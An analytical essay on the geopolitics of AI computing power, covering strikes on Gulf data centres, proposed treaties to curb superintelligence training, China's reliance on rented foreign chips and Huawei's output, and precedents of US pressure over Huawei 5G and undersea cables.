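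The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. About a dozen core cloud services failed. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the outage had affected financial institutions. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited, partly because AWS spreads its services over several sites and could tell customers to move to other regions. But the sites in each region are within 100 kilometres of one another, and their guards and fences cannot stop missiles.

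Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026) reports that in September, more than six months later, AWS was still unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its Emirati zones. Some of the damage may date from later in the war. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reports that in July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles in response to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power station. Bahrain had not commented at the time, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

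Investors' reaction is harder to judge. Reuters wrote that the first strikes raised questions about how quickly American companies would expand in the Gulf. The strikes did not stop work on Stargate UAE, whose first chips had arrived by May, but a company that has already committed billions of dollars may continue where a new investor would hesitate.

Iran is a regional power and was retaliating for attacks on its own territory, so its strikes are poor evidence of how the United States or China would treat a rival's AI project. But they show that a host can be harmed in a conflict between other countries, and that a few drones can put a data centre out of service for months. An attack on a large training site might harm its owner more than the strikes harmed AWS, because a developer cannot easily spread a training run over distant buildings. It might also do less harm to local people. Hendrycks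 and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities to limit such harm.

### Uncertain red lines and the danger of war

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk, and that belief may rest on poor intelligence. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, criticised this vagueness in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and argued for clearer limits that take effect earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should explain in advance how they would escalate and use inspections to avoid mistakes. That would help, but a host could still find that two powers had set different limits.

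The treaty's numerical limits are clearer, though Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They chose a cautious limit, and several published models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They also cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year as developers learn to do more with less computing. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, well below the ban.

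The proposed treaty would also restrict research into better methods. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. These provisions would keep the treaty up to date but make it hard for a host to plan. An operator could spend a billion dollars on a lawful data centre and find a year later that its customers' work had become illegal.

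Critics also fear that enforcement would start the wars it is supposed to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and fear a breach of the moratorium more than a conflict between nations. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes him and argues that force would probably be unnecessary, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to make leaders comply if they understood that a race for superintelligence endangered everyone, including the winner.

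That argument works best for governments that accept the danger. It works less well for a host that thinks superintelligence would be harmless or hugely profitable, which is the case where Scher and colleagues want to keep military force available. MIRI's *Summary* adds that frightened states may attack dangerous projects with or without a treaty, and that inspections and procedures for settling disputes give them alternatives. This is a reasonable answer where all the parties have signed. But the draft's promise not to retaliate binds only members, so it would not stop a non-member from retaliating if the coalition bombed its data centre.

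The history Scher and colleagues cite should also worry a host. Their precedents for using force against a dangerous technology include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Less than a year later, fighting with Iran had spread to commercial data centres in two other countries. Scher and colleagues themselves say that precedents show such measures are feasible, but not that they work.

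### Sovereignty and unequal burdens

The draft treaty would allow force against countries that never agreed to its rules, though treaties do not normally bind outsiders. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues rely on that right anyway, arguing that superintelligence could develop too quickly for states to wait. If they are right about the danger, a host's lack of consent seems a weak reason to let everyone die. But the treaty would also let powerful countries destroy expensive property in weaker ones because of a theory that could be mistaken.

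The burdens would also be unequal. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council, and either could veto any inspection, including one on its own territory, while a host such as Indonesia would have no veto. The council would also review whether a member had used force improperly, and because it acts only by consensus, Washington or Beijing could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI. They also give the two governments independent means of checking on each other, which may reassure Washington and Beijing but would not help Indonesia.

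MIRI accepts that monitoring would cost small countries more in proportion to their economies, and it wants the founders to pay for much of the early work. It says less about the income a host would lose. Malaysia has approved tens of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and developers might cancel some of it if they could no longer use the centres for advanced training. Malaysian universities and companies would benefit from access to a coalition's supervised chips, but the data centres' owners would still have loans to repay.

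## How much rival developers need computing power abroad

Pressure on a host country can hold back a developer only if the developer needs the host's data centres. About 72 per cent of the AI computing installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so the need for computing abroad matters most for Chinese companies. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they rent abroad. Data-centre owners rarely publish lists of customers, and Epoch's figures, which come largely from customs records, count a chip in Johor as Malaysian regardless of who uses it.

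The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, relaying Nikkei Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives IFP's figures in *H100 equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Rented computing makes up 1 million of 4.6 million in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Those shares are 22 and 32 per cent, so "a quarter" slightly overstates the 2026 share.

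IFP's totals combine Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Neither news report gives a margin of error. IFP made the projection while urging Washington to restrict foreign cloud services, so the projection presumably does not account for the November 2026 rule.

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China rented more than a third of its computing, then lowered that estimate to about a fifth in November after building a new model. It put the rented amount at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, which is higher than IFP's estimate. The share is lower because ChinaTalk thinks China has more computing at home.

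| Estimate | Rented abroad | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| IFP, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | about 6 million (implied) | about 20% |
| ChinaTalk, clusters of over 2,000 chips | 1.2 million | about 3.6 million (implied) | about 33% |

The last row matters most for training advanced models, which takes thousands of chips working together. Rented chips tend to be in large clusters, while many of the chips in China are spread across smaller ones.

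The totals are less certain than the rented amounts. In the spring, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* described two attempts to count all of China's AI computing. One added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access, and came to about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services need and came to 2.8 million, though its author admitted to a good deal of guesswork. The total implied in November is more than twice as high. China installed many chips in those seven months, but the increase is so large that part of it probably comes from the new model.

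Chinese statistics offer a rough check. China had 2,592 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) of AI computing at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. If this figure counts 16-bit operations, as such Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. Adding between 1 million and 1.2 million rented chips would put the rented share at 28 to 32 per cent. But the official figure may leave out smuggled chips, in which case the rented share would be smaller.

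The best physical evidence comes from the data centres. Using Epoch's tracking, ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100 equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, where the tenants are probably Chinese. A rented total of around a million is therefore plausible. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94 per cent of the foreign computing that Epoch tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants, so the estimate could change quickly if one landlord's tenants turned out not to be Chinese.

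### Training models and serving customers

Training a large model takes weeks or months on fast chips, but the chips can be in another country. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, because uploading it might have taken months. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips, just above the minimum that ChinaTalk considers useful for advanced training.

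Serving customers, which engineers call *inference*, can be done with weaker chips than training, but the work grows with the number of users and never finishes. Chinese chips already run popular models for customers and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. A company with mostly Chinese users can therefore serve them from within China more easily than it can train its next model there.

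Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a similar distinction. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes him as expecting limits on remote access to have a major effect on *pre-training*, the long first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities. Later training, which refines a model for particular tasks, needs less computing.

Still, some of the rented chips must be serving customers. 24 Chasa reports that a Chinese official expects inference to take 85 per cent of the country's AI computing. If that were already true of all the computing Chinese companies use, training would need only 15 per cent, a smaller share than they rent abroad. In theory, they could then move all their training to China by serving fewer people. An unknown part of the capacity in Johor probably runs ByteDance's video services, which may never have needed the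 best chips.

Serving fewer people would be costly. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers after it released Kimi K3, and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity. If a developer in that position lost its foreign servers, it would have to choose between serving its customers and training its next model.

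H100 equivalents are also a poor measure of how well a chip can serve customers, because they count only arithmetic. While a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. Epoch AI has begun to publish an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, according to its *Our latest work*. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but has comparable memory speed. It counts as half an H100 in the estimates above, but may perform much closer to a whole one when writing answers. Converting everything into H100s therefore makes China look worse equipped to serve customers than it is.

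### Which chips the leading Chinese developers used

Chinese developers rarely say where they trained a model. Most of what outsiders know comes from American officials, a few analysts and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Developer | Reported hardware | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, for Kimi K3 | The White House, according to an American analyst |
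| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group | Nvidia Blackwell chips, for their latest models | One former OpenAI researcher |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese chips, for a model with a trillion parameters | Meituan |
| DeepSeek | Huawei Ascend 950, for its planned V5 model | A press report |
| Zhipu | Ascend systems, and apparently foreign computing too | An analyst and unnamed sources |

The Thai claim is the most specific. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation repeated it in the Hindustan Times interview *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. The White House may have intelligence to support the claim, but it was also defending a policy.

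In November 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue posted findings on X that ChinaTalk describes as evidence that six models from four companies carry the "fingerprint" of Blackwell chips, which American sellers may not ship to China. Even if he is right, the fingerprint cannot show whether a company rented the chips abroad or smuggled them into China. Smuggling is a possible explanation because so many chips have entered China that way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power China had at the time. Pressure on those who rent out chips abroad would not affect chips already in China.

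Companies differ widely in how much they depend on foreign computing. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin interviewed, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu has been adapting its work to Huawei's Ascend chips, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that its next model was late. One of them thought the new American restrictions could delay it further. If that person is right, a developer can work closely with Huawei and still need foreign computing.

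Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, made the boldest claim for Chinese hardware: a successful run on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's plausibility as an open technical question. Such a run would be impressive, but its success would not show how long it took or how often it failed, which determine whether a competitor would want to do the same.

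### The chips Beijing turns down

The quickest replacement for rented chips would be Nvidia's H200, which Washington has allowed companies to sell to China under licence since January 2026. It does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The American government reportedly limits each customer to 75,000 chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Fourteen customers buying the maximum would more than replace the 1 million H100 equivalents that IFP thinks China rents.

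Hardly any H200s have reached China. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* reports that American officials said in mid-2026 that the number of Nvidia processors shipped there since the change was "trivial". 80,000 Hours explains that Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying to protect its own chip industry. Reports in August said Beijing might relent, but TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) found shipments still highly uncertain.

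China's need for foreign data centres is partly a result of its own policy of restricting purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. That policy made more sense while Chinese developers could rent better chips in Malaysia. If they lose that option, Beijing will have a stronger reason to let them buy H200s, and Washington will have to decide whether to keep licensing sales that would undo much of the effect of the November 2026 rule. H200s would still be an imperfect substitute, since it takes more than three to match one of Nvidia's newer B300s.

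Chinese companies also get computing power legally from graphics cards made for gaming and design. 80,000 Hours says they bought more than a million in 2026, choosing ones just under the American limits. The cards are useful for serving customers but less so for large training runs, because they lack the fast links between chips that training requires.

### How much Huawei can supply

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and it is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power.

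IFP is more pessimistic. According to the Hudson Institute, it expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed a very generous 2 million chips for 2026 and still put Huawei's computing power at no more than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about four, but none of these forecasters thinks Huawei is close to catching up.

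Each Ascend chip is also much weaker than its American rival. Nvidia's B300 can in theory do 13.5 million billion 4-bit operations a second, nearly seven times the Ascend 950's 2 million billion. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Software widens the gap again, because Nvidia's tools use more of a chip's capacity and Chinese engineers know them well. Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing before the export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

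Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Leading AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. Epoch breaks down Huawei's production for 2026 by the memory each chip uses:

| Ascend model | Units | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
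| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

80,000 Hours says only about 16 per cent of Huawei's chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory. That fits the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM but leaves out the 950PR, so the true share is probably well over half. The 950PR can use slower memory because Huawei designed it for reading a customer's request, which needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than writing the reply. It is a poor replacement for a Blackwell chip in a training cluster.

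Epoch expects Huawei to use up its old stockpile in 2026, and Huawei will then find it hard to match the 430,000 chips that depended on it. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling would help, but even if smuggled memory amounted to ten times what China makes for Huawei in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

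Huawei has beaten expectations before, and may be doing so again. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress wrote that Huawei did not plan a chip as good as the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. ServerNews reports that Huawei has since moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT training chip up by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. If this is the chip the institute had in mind, its forecast is already out of date. But an earlier launch would not solve the memory shortage.

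Chinese chips now dominate sales inside China, but chips are still in short supply there. TrendForce expects Chinese products to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market in 2026. Their share is large because Beijing has told companies to avoid Nvidia and Washington restricts what Nvidia can sell. In a June survey cited by The Business Times, Chinese technology executives planned to spend 46 per cent of their chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30 per cent.

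### Data centres in Inner Mongolia

China has plenty of money, land and electricity for data centres. It plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) on them over five years and to buy at least 80 per cent of the technology from local suppliers, according to The Business Times. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that one campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, opened in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts.

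DeepSeek reportedly plans a data centre of about 1 gigawatt in the same area. People familiar with the project expect it to begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data centre Huawei already runs, also in Inner Mongolia, gets 81,000 H100 equivalents from 170 megawatts. At the same rate, DeepSeek's gigawatt of Ascend chips would provide about 480,000, though newer chips should do better. That is a little under half of what IFP thinks China rented in 2026. To fill the building, DeepSeek would need more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch projects that Stargate UAE would get about 2 million H100 equivalents from its first gigawatt.

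By 2028, the project might make DeepSeek largely independent of computing power rented abroad. It would do little for Moonshot, which would be competing with DeepSeek for the same Huawei chips.

### What exports cost China

Every Ascend chip that Huawei sells abroad is one that a Chinese developer can't use at home, but so far the numbers are tiny. The 2,008 chips Huawei offered in Egypt are about 0.13 per cent of its 2026 production, and a 3,000-chip system in Malaysia would take 0.2 per cent. Beijing can easily spare that many to win a first foreign customer.

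If Huawei sold as much as a tenth of its output abroad, China would give up about 88,000 H100 equivalents a year, more than the whole Horinger data centre has. A Chinese developer could rent some of those chips back from the foreign buyer, but it would then depend on a foreign host again, which domestic chips are supposed to prevent. Washington also benefits in one respect when a host buys Huawei's chips, because the purchase uses up part of China's scarcest resource. Washington's warnings against Ascend tend to obscure this benefit.

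Beijing could reduce the cost by exporting older chips, as Huawei may do in part of its Egyptian bid. But older chips are less attractive to a host that can get American ones, so this works best with customers Nvidia has neglected.

### How much computing would remain

If China rented a share *s* of its computing abroad, lost all of it in a cutoff, and replaced a fraction *r* of the loss, it would have 1 − *s*(1 − *r*) of its original computing left. For example, if it rented a quarter and replaced half of that, it would keep 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, or 87.5 per cent.

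| Share rented abroad | None replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| One quarter | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| One third | 67% | 83% | 100% |

Only chips beyond Huawei's expected production count as replacements for China's rented computing, because that production is already part of China's total. Without H200s, China could probably replace well under half of its rented computing within a year, since Huawei would have to make more chips than forecast and the supply of memory already limits that forecast. If Beijing let companies buy H200s and Washington approved the orders, they could replace half or more.

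Even the worst case leaves China with more computing than it has now. Subtract IFP's 2.8 million rented H100s from its total of 8.8 million for the end of 2027, and 6 million remain. That is 30 per cent more than China's entire 2026 supply, rented chips included. A successful cutoff would slow China's growth a good deal, but it would not shrink the industry. (How much later Chinese models would then appear is a separate calculation.)

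Losses would also vary more between companies than the averages suggest. A company that trained mostly in Thailand or Malaysia might lose nearly all its large clusters, while one with its own Nvidia chips in China might lose none. Chinese companies could share their remaining chips, or the government could make them share, but they are competitors and all of them are short of chips.

Partial enforcement would reduce the loss further. If inspectors closed off 60 per cent of the rented quarter and China replaced none of it, 85 per cent of its computing would remain. A complete cutoff with half the chips replaced would leave a similar total, so an outsider who saw only the total would struggle to tell weak enforcement from successful substitution.

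### What would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be a breakdown of how Chinese tenants use the three large Johor sites. The operators know how many chips each customer rents, and a chip's power use and network traffic can help distinguish a long training run from a video service. ChinaTalk argued in the spring that Washington needed rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, partly because it could not otherwise know how much computing China was using. The November 2026 rule should produce some of those records, though BIS may not publish them.

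Other researchers could test DePue's fingerprinting method on models whose hardware is known. If it correctly identifies Blackwell chips there, his claim about the four Chinese companies will be much more credible. Customs figures would show whether H200s are arriving in China. Engineers could take apart the Ascend chips that Huawei sells in 2027 to see whose memory is inside, as they did with the 910C, which contained South Korean HBM.

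The rule's effects may show how much Chinese companies need computing power abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. If that capacity stays empty and Chinese companies keep releasing strong models on schedule, they needed it less than IFP and ChinaTalk suppose. Distillation would complicate this test, because a company could improve its model by training it on an American model's answers, without replacing the chips.

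Chan thinks the "real benchmark" will be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Ascend 950s that year. A strong V5 would be good evidence that a leading developer can do without foreign data centres, provided DeepSeek disclosed how many chips it used and for how long.

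## Whether host governments comply and keep complying

Chinese developers lose computing abroad only if host governments, or the companies they regulate, do what Washington asks. Compliance can mean four different things, though officials often call a host compliant after only an announcement. A government can make a *promise*, as Malaysia did in May 2025 when it pledged to respect export controls. It can write a *rule*, such as a ban or a permit requirement. It can *enforce* the rule by inspecting sites and penalising offenders. And the *result* can last, with the rival's equipment or customers still gone years later, after the officials who complained have moved on. Promises are easy to make, but enforcement may drive away a paying tenant, so a government that wants to keep both powers content has good reason to promise a lot and carry out very few inspections.

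Pressure over AI chips is too recent for anyone to know which results will last. The closest precedent is the American campaign against Huawei's mobile-network equipment, which began in 2018.

### The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment

Telecoms companies were then preparing to build 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Huawei was the world's largest maker of the equipment they needed and sold it fairly cheaply. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use this equipment to spy on other countries or disrupt their networks, so they toured the world urging governments to keep it out.

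At first US officials relied mostly on persuasion, and many allies were unconvinced. In early 2019 the head of the British operator Vodafone complained that the US had shown European authorities no evidence of the risk from Huawei, according to Fortune (2019). German security officials said they had received no "concrete indications" against the company. US officials then turned to threats. AFPC's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 19* records that in March 2020 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, told a Senate committee that allies' use of Huawei could severely affect America's ability to share intelligence and operational plans with them.

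Britain should have been especially sensitive to that threat because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Yet in January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. British security officials already considered Huawei a high-risk supplier but thought they could manage the risk.

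The British government changed its mind about Huawei after the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended a foreign direct product rule in May 2020, so that chip makers using American tools could no longer freely make Huawei's chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for their security. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

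Trump claimed much of the credit for Britain's July 2020 decision to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, while a British minister attributed it to a technical assessment. Both were partly right, because an export rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security had prompted the assessment. Domestic politics also mattered. Dozens of Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei in March, and Beijing's new security law for Hong Kong had hardened opinion against China.

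The British decision has lasted through several changes of prime minister. In October 2022 the government turned it into a legal direction to 35 operators. But it gave some of them eleven more months than planned, until December 2023, to remove Huawei from the *core*, the central part of a network that routes traffic and manages customers' accounts.

Germany moved much more slowly. The American ambassador warned in March 2019 that the two countries might share less intelligence if Huawei took part in German 5G, and later that year the Chinese ambassador hinted at consequences for German car makers if Huawei was excluded. In 2021 parliament gave the government the power to bar suppliers it considered untrustworthy. The government did not use that power against Huawei for years, and the consultancy Strand Consult estimated that Huawei supplied 59 per cent of Germany's 5G radio equipment in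 2022. The interior ministry reached an agreement with the main operators only in July 2024. The operators agreed to remove Chinese parts from the core by the end of 2026 and replace the software that manages their antennas by the end of 2029, but they can keep much of the Chinese hardware.

*Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, a comparison of Japan, Britain and Germany, notes that technical experts were divided over the danger in both Britain and Germany. Both countries faced the same uncertainty about Huawei's chip supply, so that uncertainty cannot fully explain why only Britain acted in 2020. German industry had more to lose in China, and Washington does not appear to have carried out its threat over intelligence sharing.

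In 2021 the United Arab Emirates was negotiating to buy 50 American F-35 fighter jets, and American officials reportedly wanted Huawei out of its mobile networks before the jets arrived. The Emirates kept Huawei, and in December it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France and suspended the F-35 talks, citing cost and restrictions on its sovereignty. The Emirati AI company G42 gave up Huawei a few years later, when it wanted American AI chips, which France could not have supplied.

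### What 70 governments did about Huawei

Three countries cannot establish a pattern. Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei*, compared 70 of the world's larger economies. They used news reports to place each country on a four-point scale as of 15 October 2021:

| Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full use | 18 | Hungary, Kazakhstan, United Arab Emirates |
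| 2. Open approach | 23 | Brazil, Chile, South Korea |
| 3. Considerable restrictions, or operators that chose other suppliers | 23 | Germany, Malaysia, Singapore |
| 4. Full ban | 6 | Britain, Japan, Sweden |

About three years into the campaign, then, 29 of the 70 were keeping Huawei out to a considerable degree and 41 were not.

Christie and colleagues tested what predicted governments' hostility to Huawei. They used an *ordered logit*, a statistical model for outcomes that can be ranked but have no measurable distance between them. The model assumes that each government has an underlying degree of hostility and moves to a stricter category when that hostility passes a threshold.

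The number of American troops in a country was the strongest predictor of how strictly it restricted Huawei. The coefficient is 0.283 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, having ten times as many troops multiplies the odds of being in a stricter category by 10^0.283, or about 1.9. A country with the fewest troops had an estimated 44 per cent chance of using Huawei without restriction and a 2 per cent chance of banning it. For a country with the most troops, the chances were 5 and 25 per cent. Buying weapons from the United States had a similar effect. Trade with the United States had no effect, while countries that imported more from China were somewhat more welcoming to Huawei.

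If governments fear for their protection more than for their exports, the US threat to restrict imports from hosts that tolerate evasion may achieve less than Washington expects. But the study cannot show that hosting American troops made any government comply, because fear of China may lead a government both to invite American soldiers and to reject Huawei. Christie and colleagues also tested security ties, national power and trade in three separate models, so the result for troops does not control for a country's wealth or military spending. The three countries with the most American troops, Japan, Germany and South Korea, are in three different categories.

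The scale also does not separate a country's rules from the equipment its networks use. It rates Germany as restrictive in 2021, but in 2022 Strand Consult estimated that Huawei supplied more than half of Germany's 5G radio equipment. A rating from a single point in time cannot show whether a policy lasts. In March 2022 Turkey's main telecoms company signed an agreement with Huawei, and in May Canada announced a full ban. Malaysia was rated restrictive partly because its state-owned 5G company had chosen Ericsson, but in 2025 the operator building a second national network picked Huawei and ZTE, despite earlier warnings from American and European diplomats.

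### The SeaMeWe-6 cable

Undersea cables carry more than 95 per cent of international internet traffic, and data centres need them to reach foreign customers. More than a dozen telecoms and technology companies, some of them state-owned, are paying for SeaMeWe-6, a planned cable of about 19,000 kilometres from Singapore to France. In 2020 they provisionally chose HMN Technologies, a Chinese company that Huawei used to control. By February 2022 they had given the contract to SubCom, an American competitor.

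In 2023, Reuters reconstructed the change from interviews with six people involved in the deal. HMN first bid about $500 million against SubCom's $750 million. The US Commerce Department then asked American embassies to help. Ambassadors in at least six countries wrote to the local companies, and diplomats met executives in at least five to warn that Washington might soon impose sanctions on HMN. Sanctions would prevent American technology companies, the cable's most likely large customers, from renting space on it. One Asian executive received a printed spreadsheet showing how much money he stood to lose, and recalled being told that his company would go bankrupt.

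The US Trade and Development Agency also offered five companies training grants totaling $3.8 million on condition that they chose SubCom. Telecom Egypt and a subsidiary of India's Bharti Airtel got $1 million each, and companies in Djibouti, Sri Lanka and the Maldives got $600,000 each. The White House's *President Biden and G7 Leaders Formally Launch the Partnership for Global Infrastructure* (2022) credits several government agencies with having "collectively helped secure" the contract.

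SubCom's final bid was about $600 million and HMN's was $475 million. The grants covered only about 3 per cent of the $125 million difference, so they can hardly have decided the matter alone, but the warnings of sanctions could have. Suppose that sanctions would have made the cable worthless and that a working cable was worth at least $600 million to its owners, as it must have been for them to accept SubCom's price. A chance of sanctions of about 21 per cent (125 ÷ 600) would then have been enough to cancel HMN's price advantage. Several consortium members argued on the same grounds that SubCom's offer was better once they counted the risk. In December 2021 the Commerce Department put HMN on the Entity List, which showed that the warnings had been serious.

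Two Chinese state companies that were due to own a fifth of the cable left in protest. Telekom Malaysia and an Indonesian company joined, and some of the remaining members paid more. Washington got nearly everything it could have hoped for, without any foreign government having to pass a law.

Its effect on China's access was smaller. Clark notes in *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project* that the departing companies could still rent capacity on SeaMeWe-6 or use the PEACE cable, which HMN had built between the same two countries. China Unicom, a third state company, stayed in the consortium. Reuters' *Armed with bandwidth* reports that the Chinese carriers were soon planning their own $500 million cable, to be built by HMN.

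HMN did lose business abroad. It had supplied 18 per cent of the cable length that came into service over four years, but was supplying only 7 per cent of the length then under development. FiberHome, another Chinese cable maker on the Entity List, told Nikkei Asia (*China's subsea cable drive defies U.S. sanctions*) that it was getting more orders at home as Beijing tried to become self-sufficient.

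China has obstructed cables as well. Two consultants told Reuters that the country had delayed a permit for another Asian cable to cross the South China Sea because it feared the Japanese manufacturer might add spying equipment.

### The Chile–China cable

Chile has considered a direct cable to China for a decade. In Responsible Statecraft, the former Chilean diplomat Jorge Heine traces the idea to a proposal Chile made to Beijing in January 2016. He writes that Chile dropped it after Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, objected on a visit in April 2019. Chile later chose a Japanese-proposed route to Sydney over three routes to Shanghai that Huawei had studied. The Lowy Institute described the choice as a surprise and a snub to China. Google and a Chilean state company are now building a version of the Sydney route, called Humboldt, which should open in 2027.

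China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, revived the Chinese idea in a new form, proposing a cable of about 20,000 kilometres from the Valparaíso region to Hong Kong for about $500 million. HMN was among its partners, according to CNN Chile's *Cable submarino entre Chile y China sería el motivo del revocamiento* (2026).

On 20 February 2026 the US State Department revoked the visas of three Chilean officials who had handled the undersea cable application: the transport and telecommunications minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz, his deputy for telecommunications, and the deputy's chief of staff. Mufarech and Gonzalez report in *US revokes visas for Chilean minister, two officials over China cable plan* that the ban also covered their immediate families. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused the officials of having "undermined regional security in our hemisphere". Ortiz-Freuler (2026) reports in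 *Chile turned to China for an undersea cable. The U.S. said no* that Muñoz learnt of the revocation from an email that morning.

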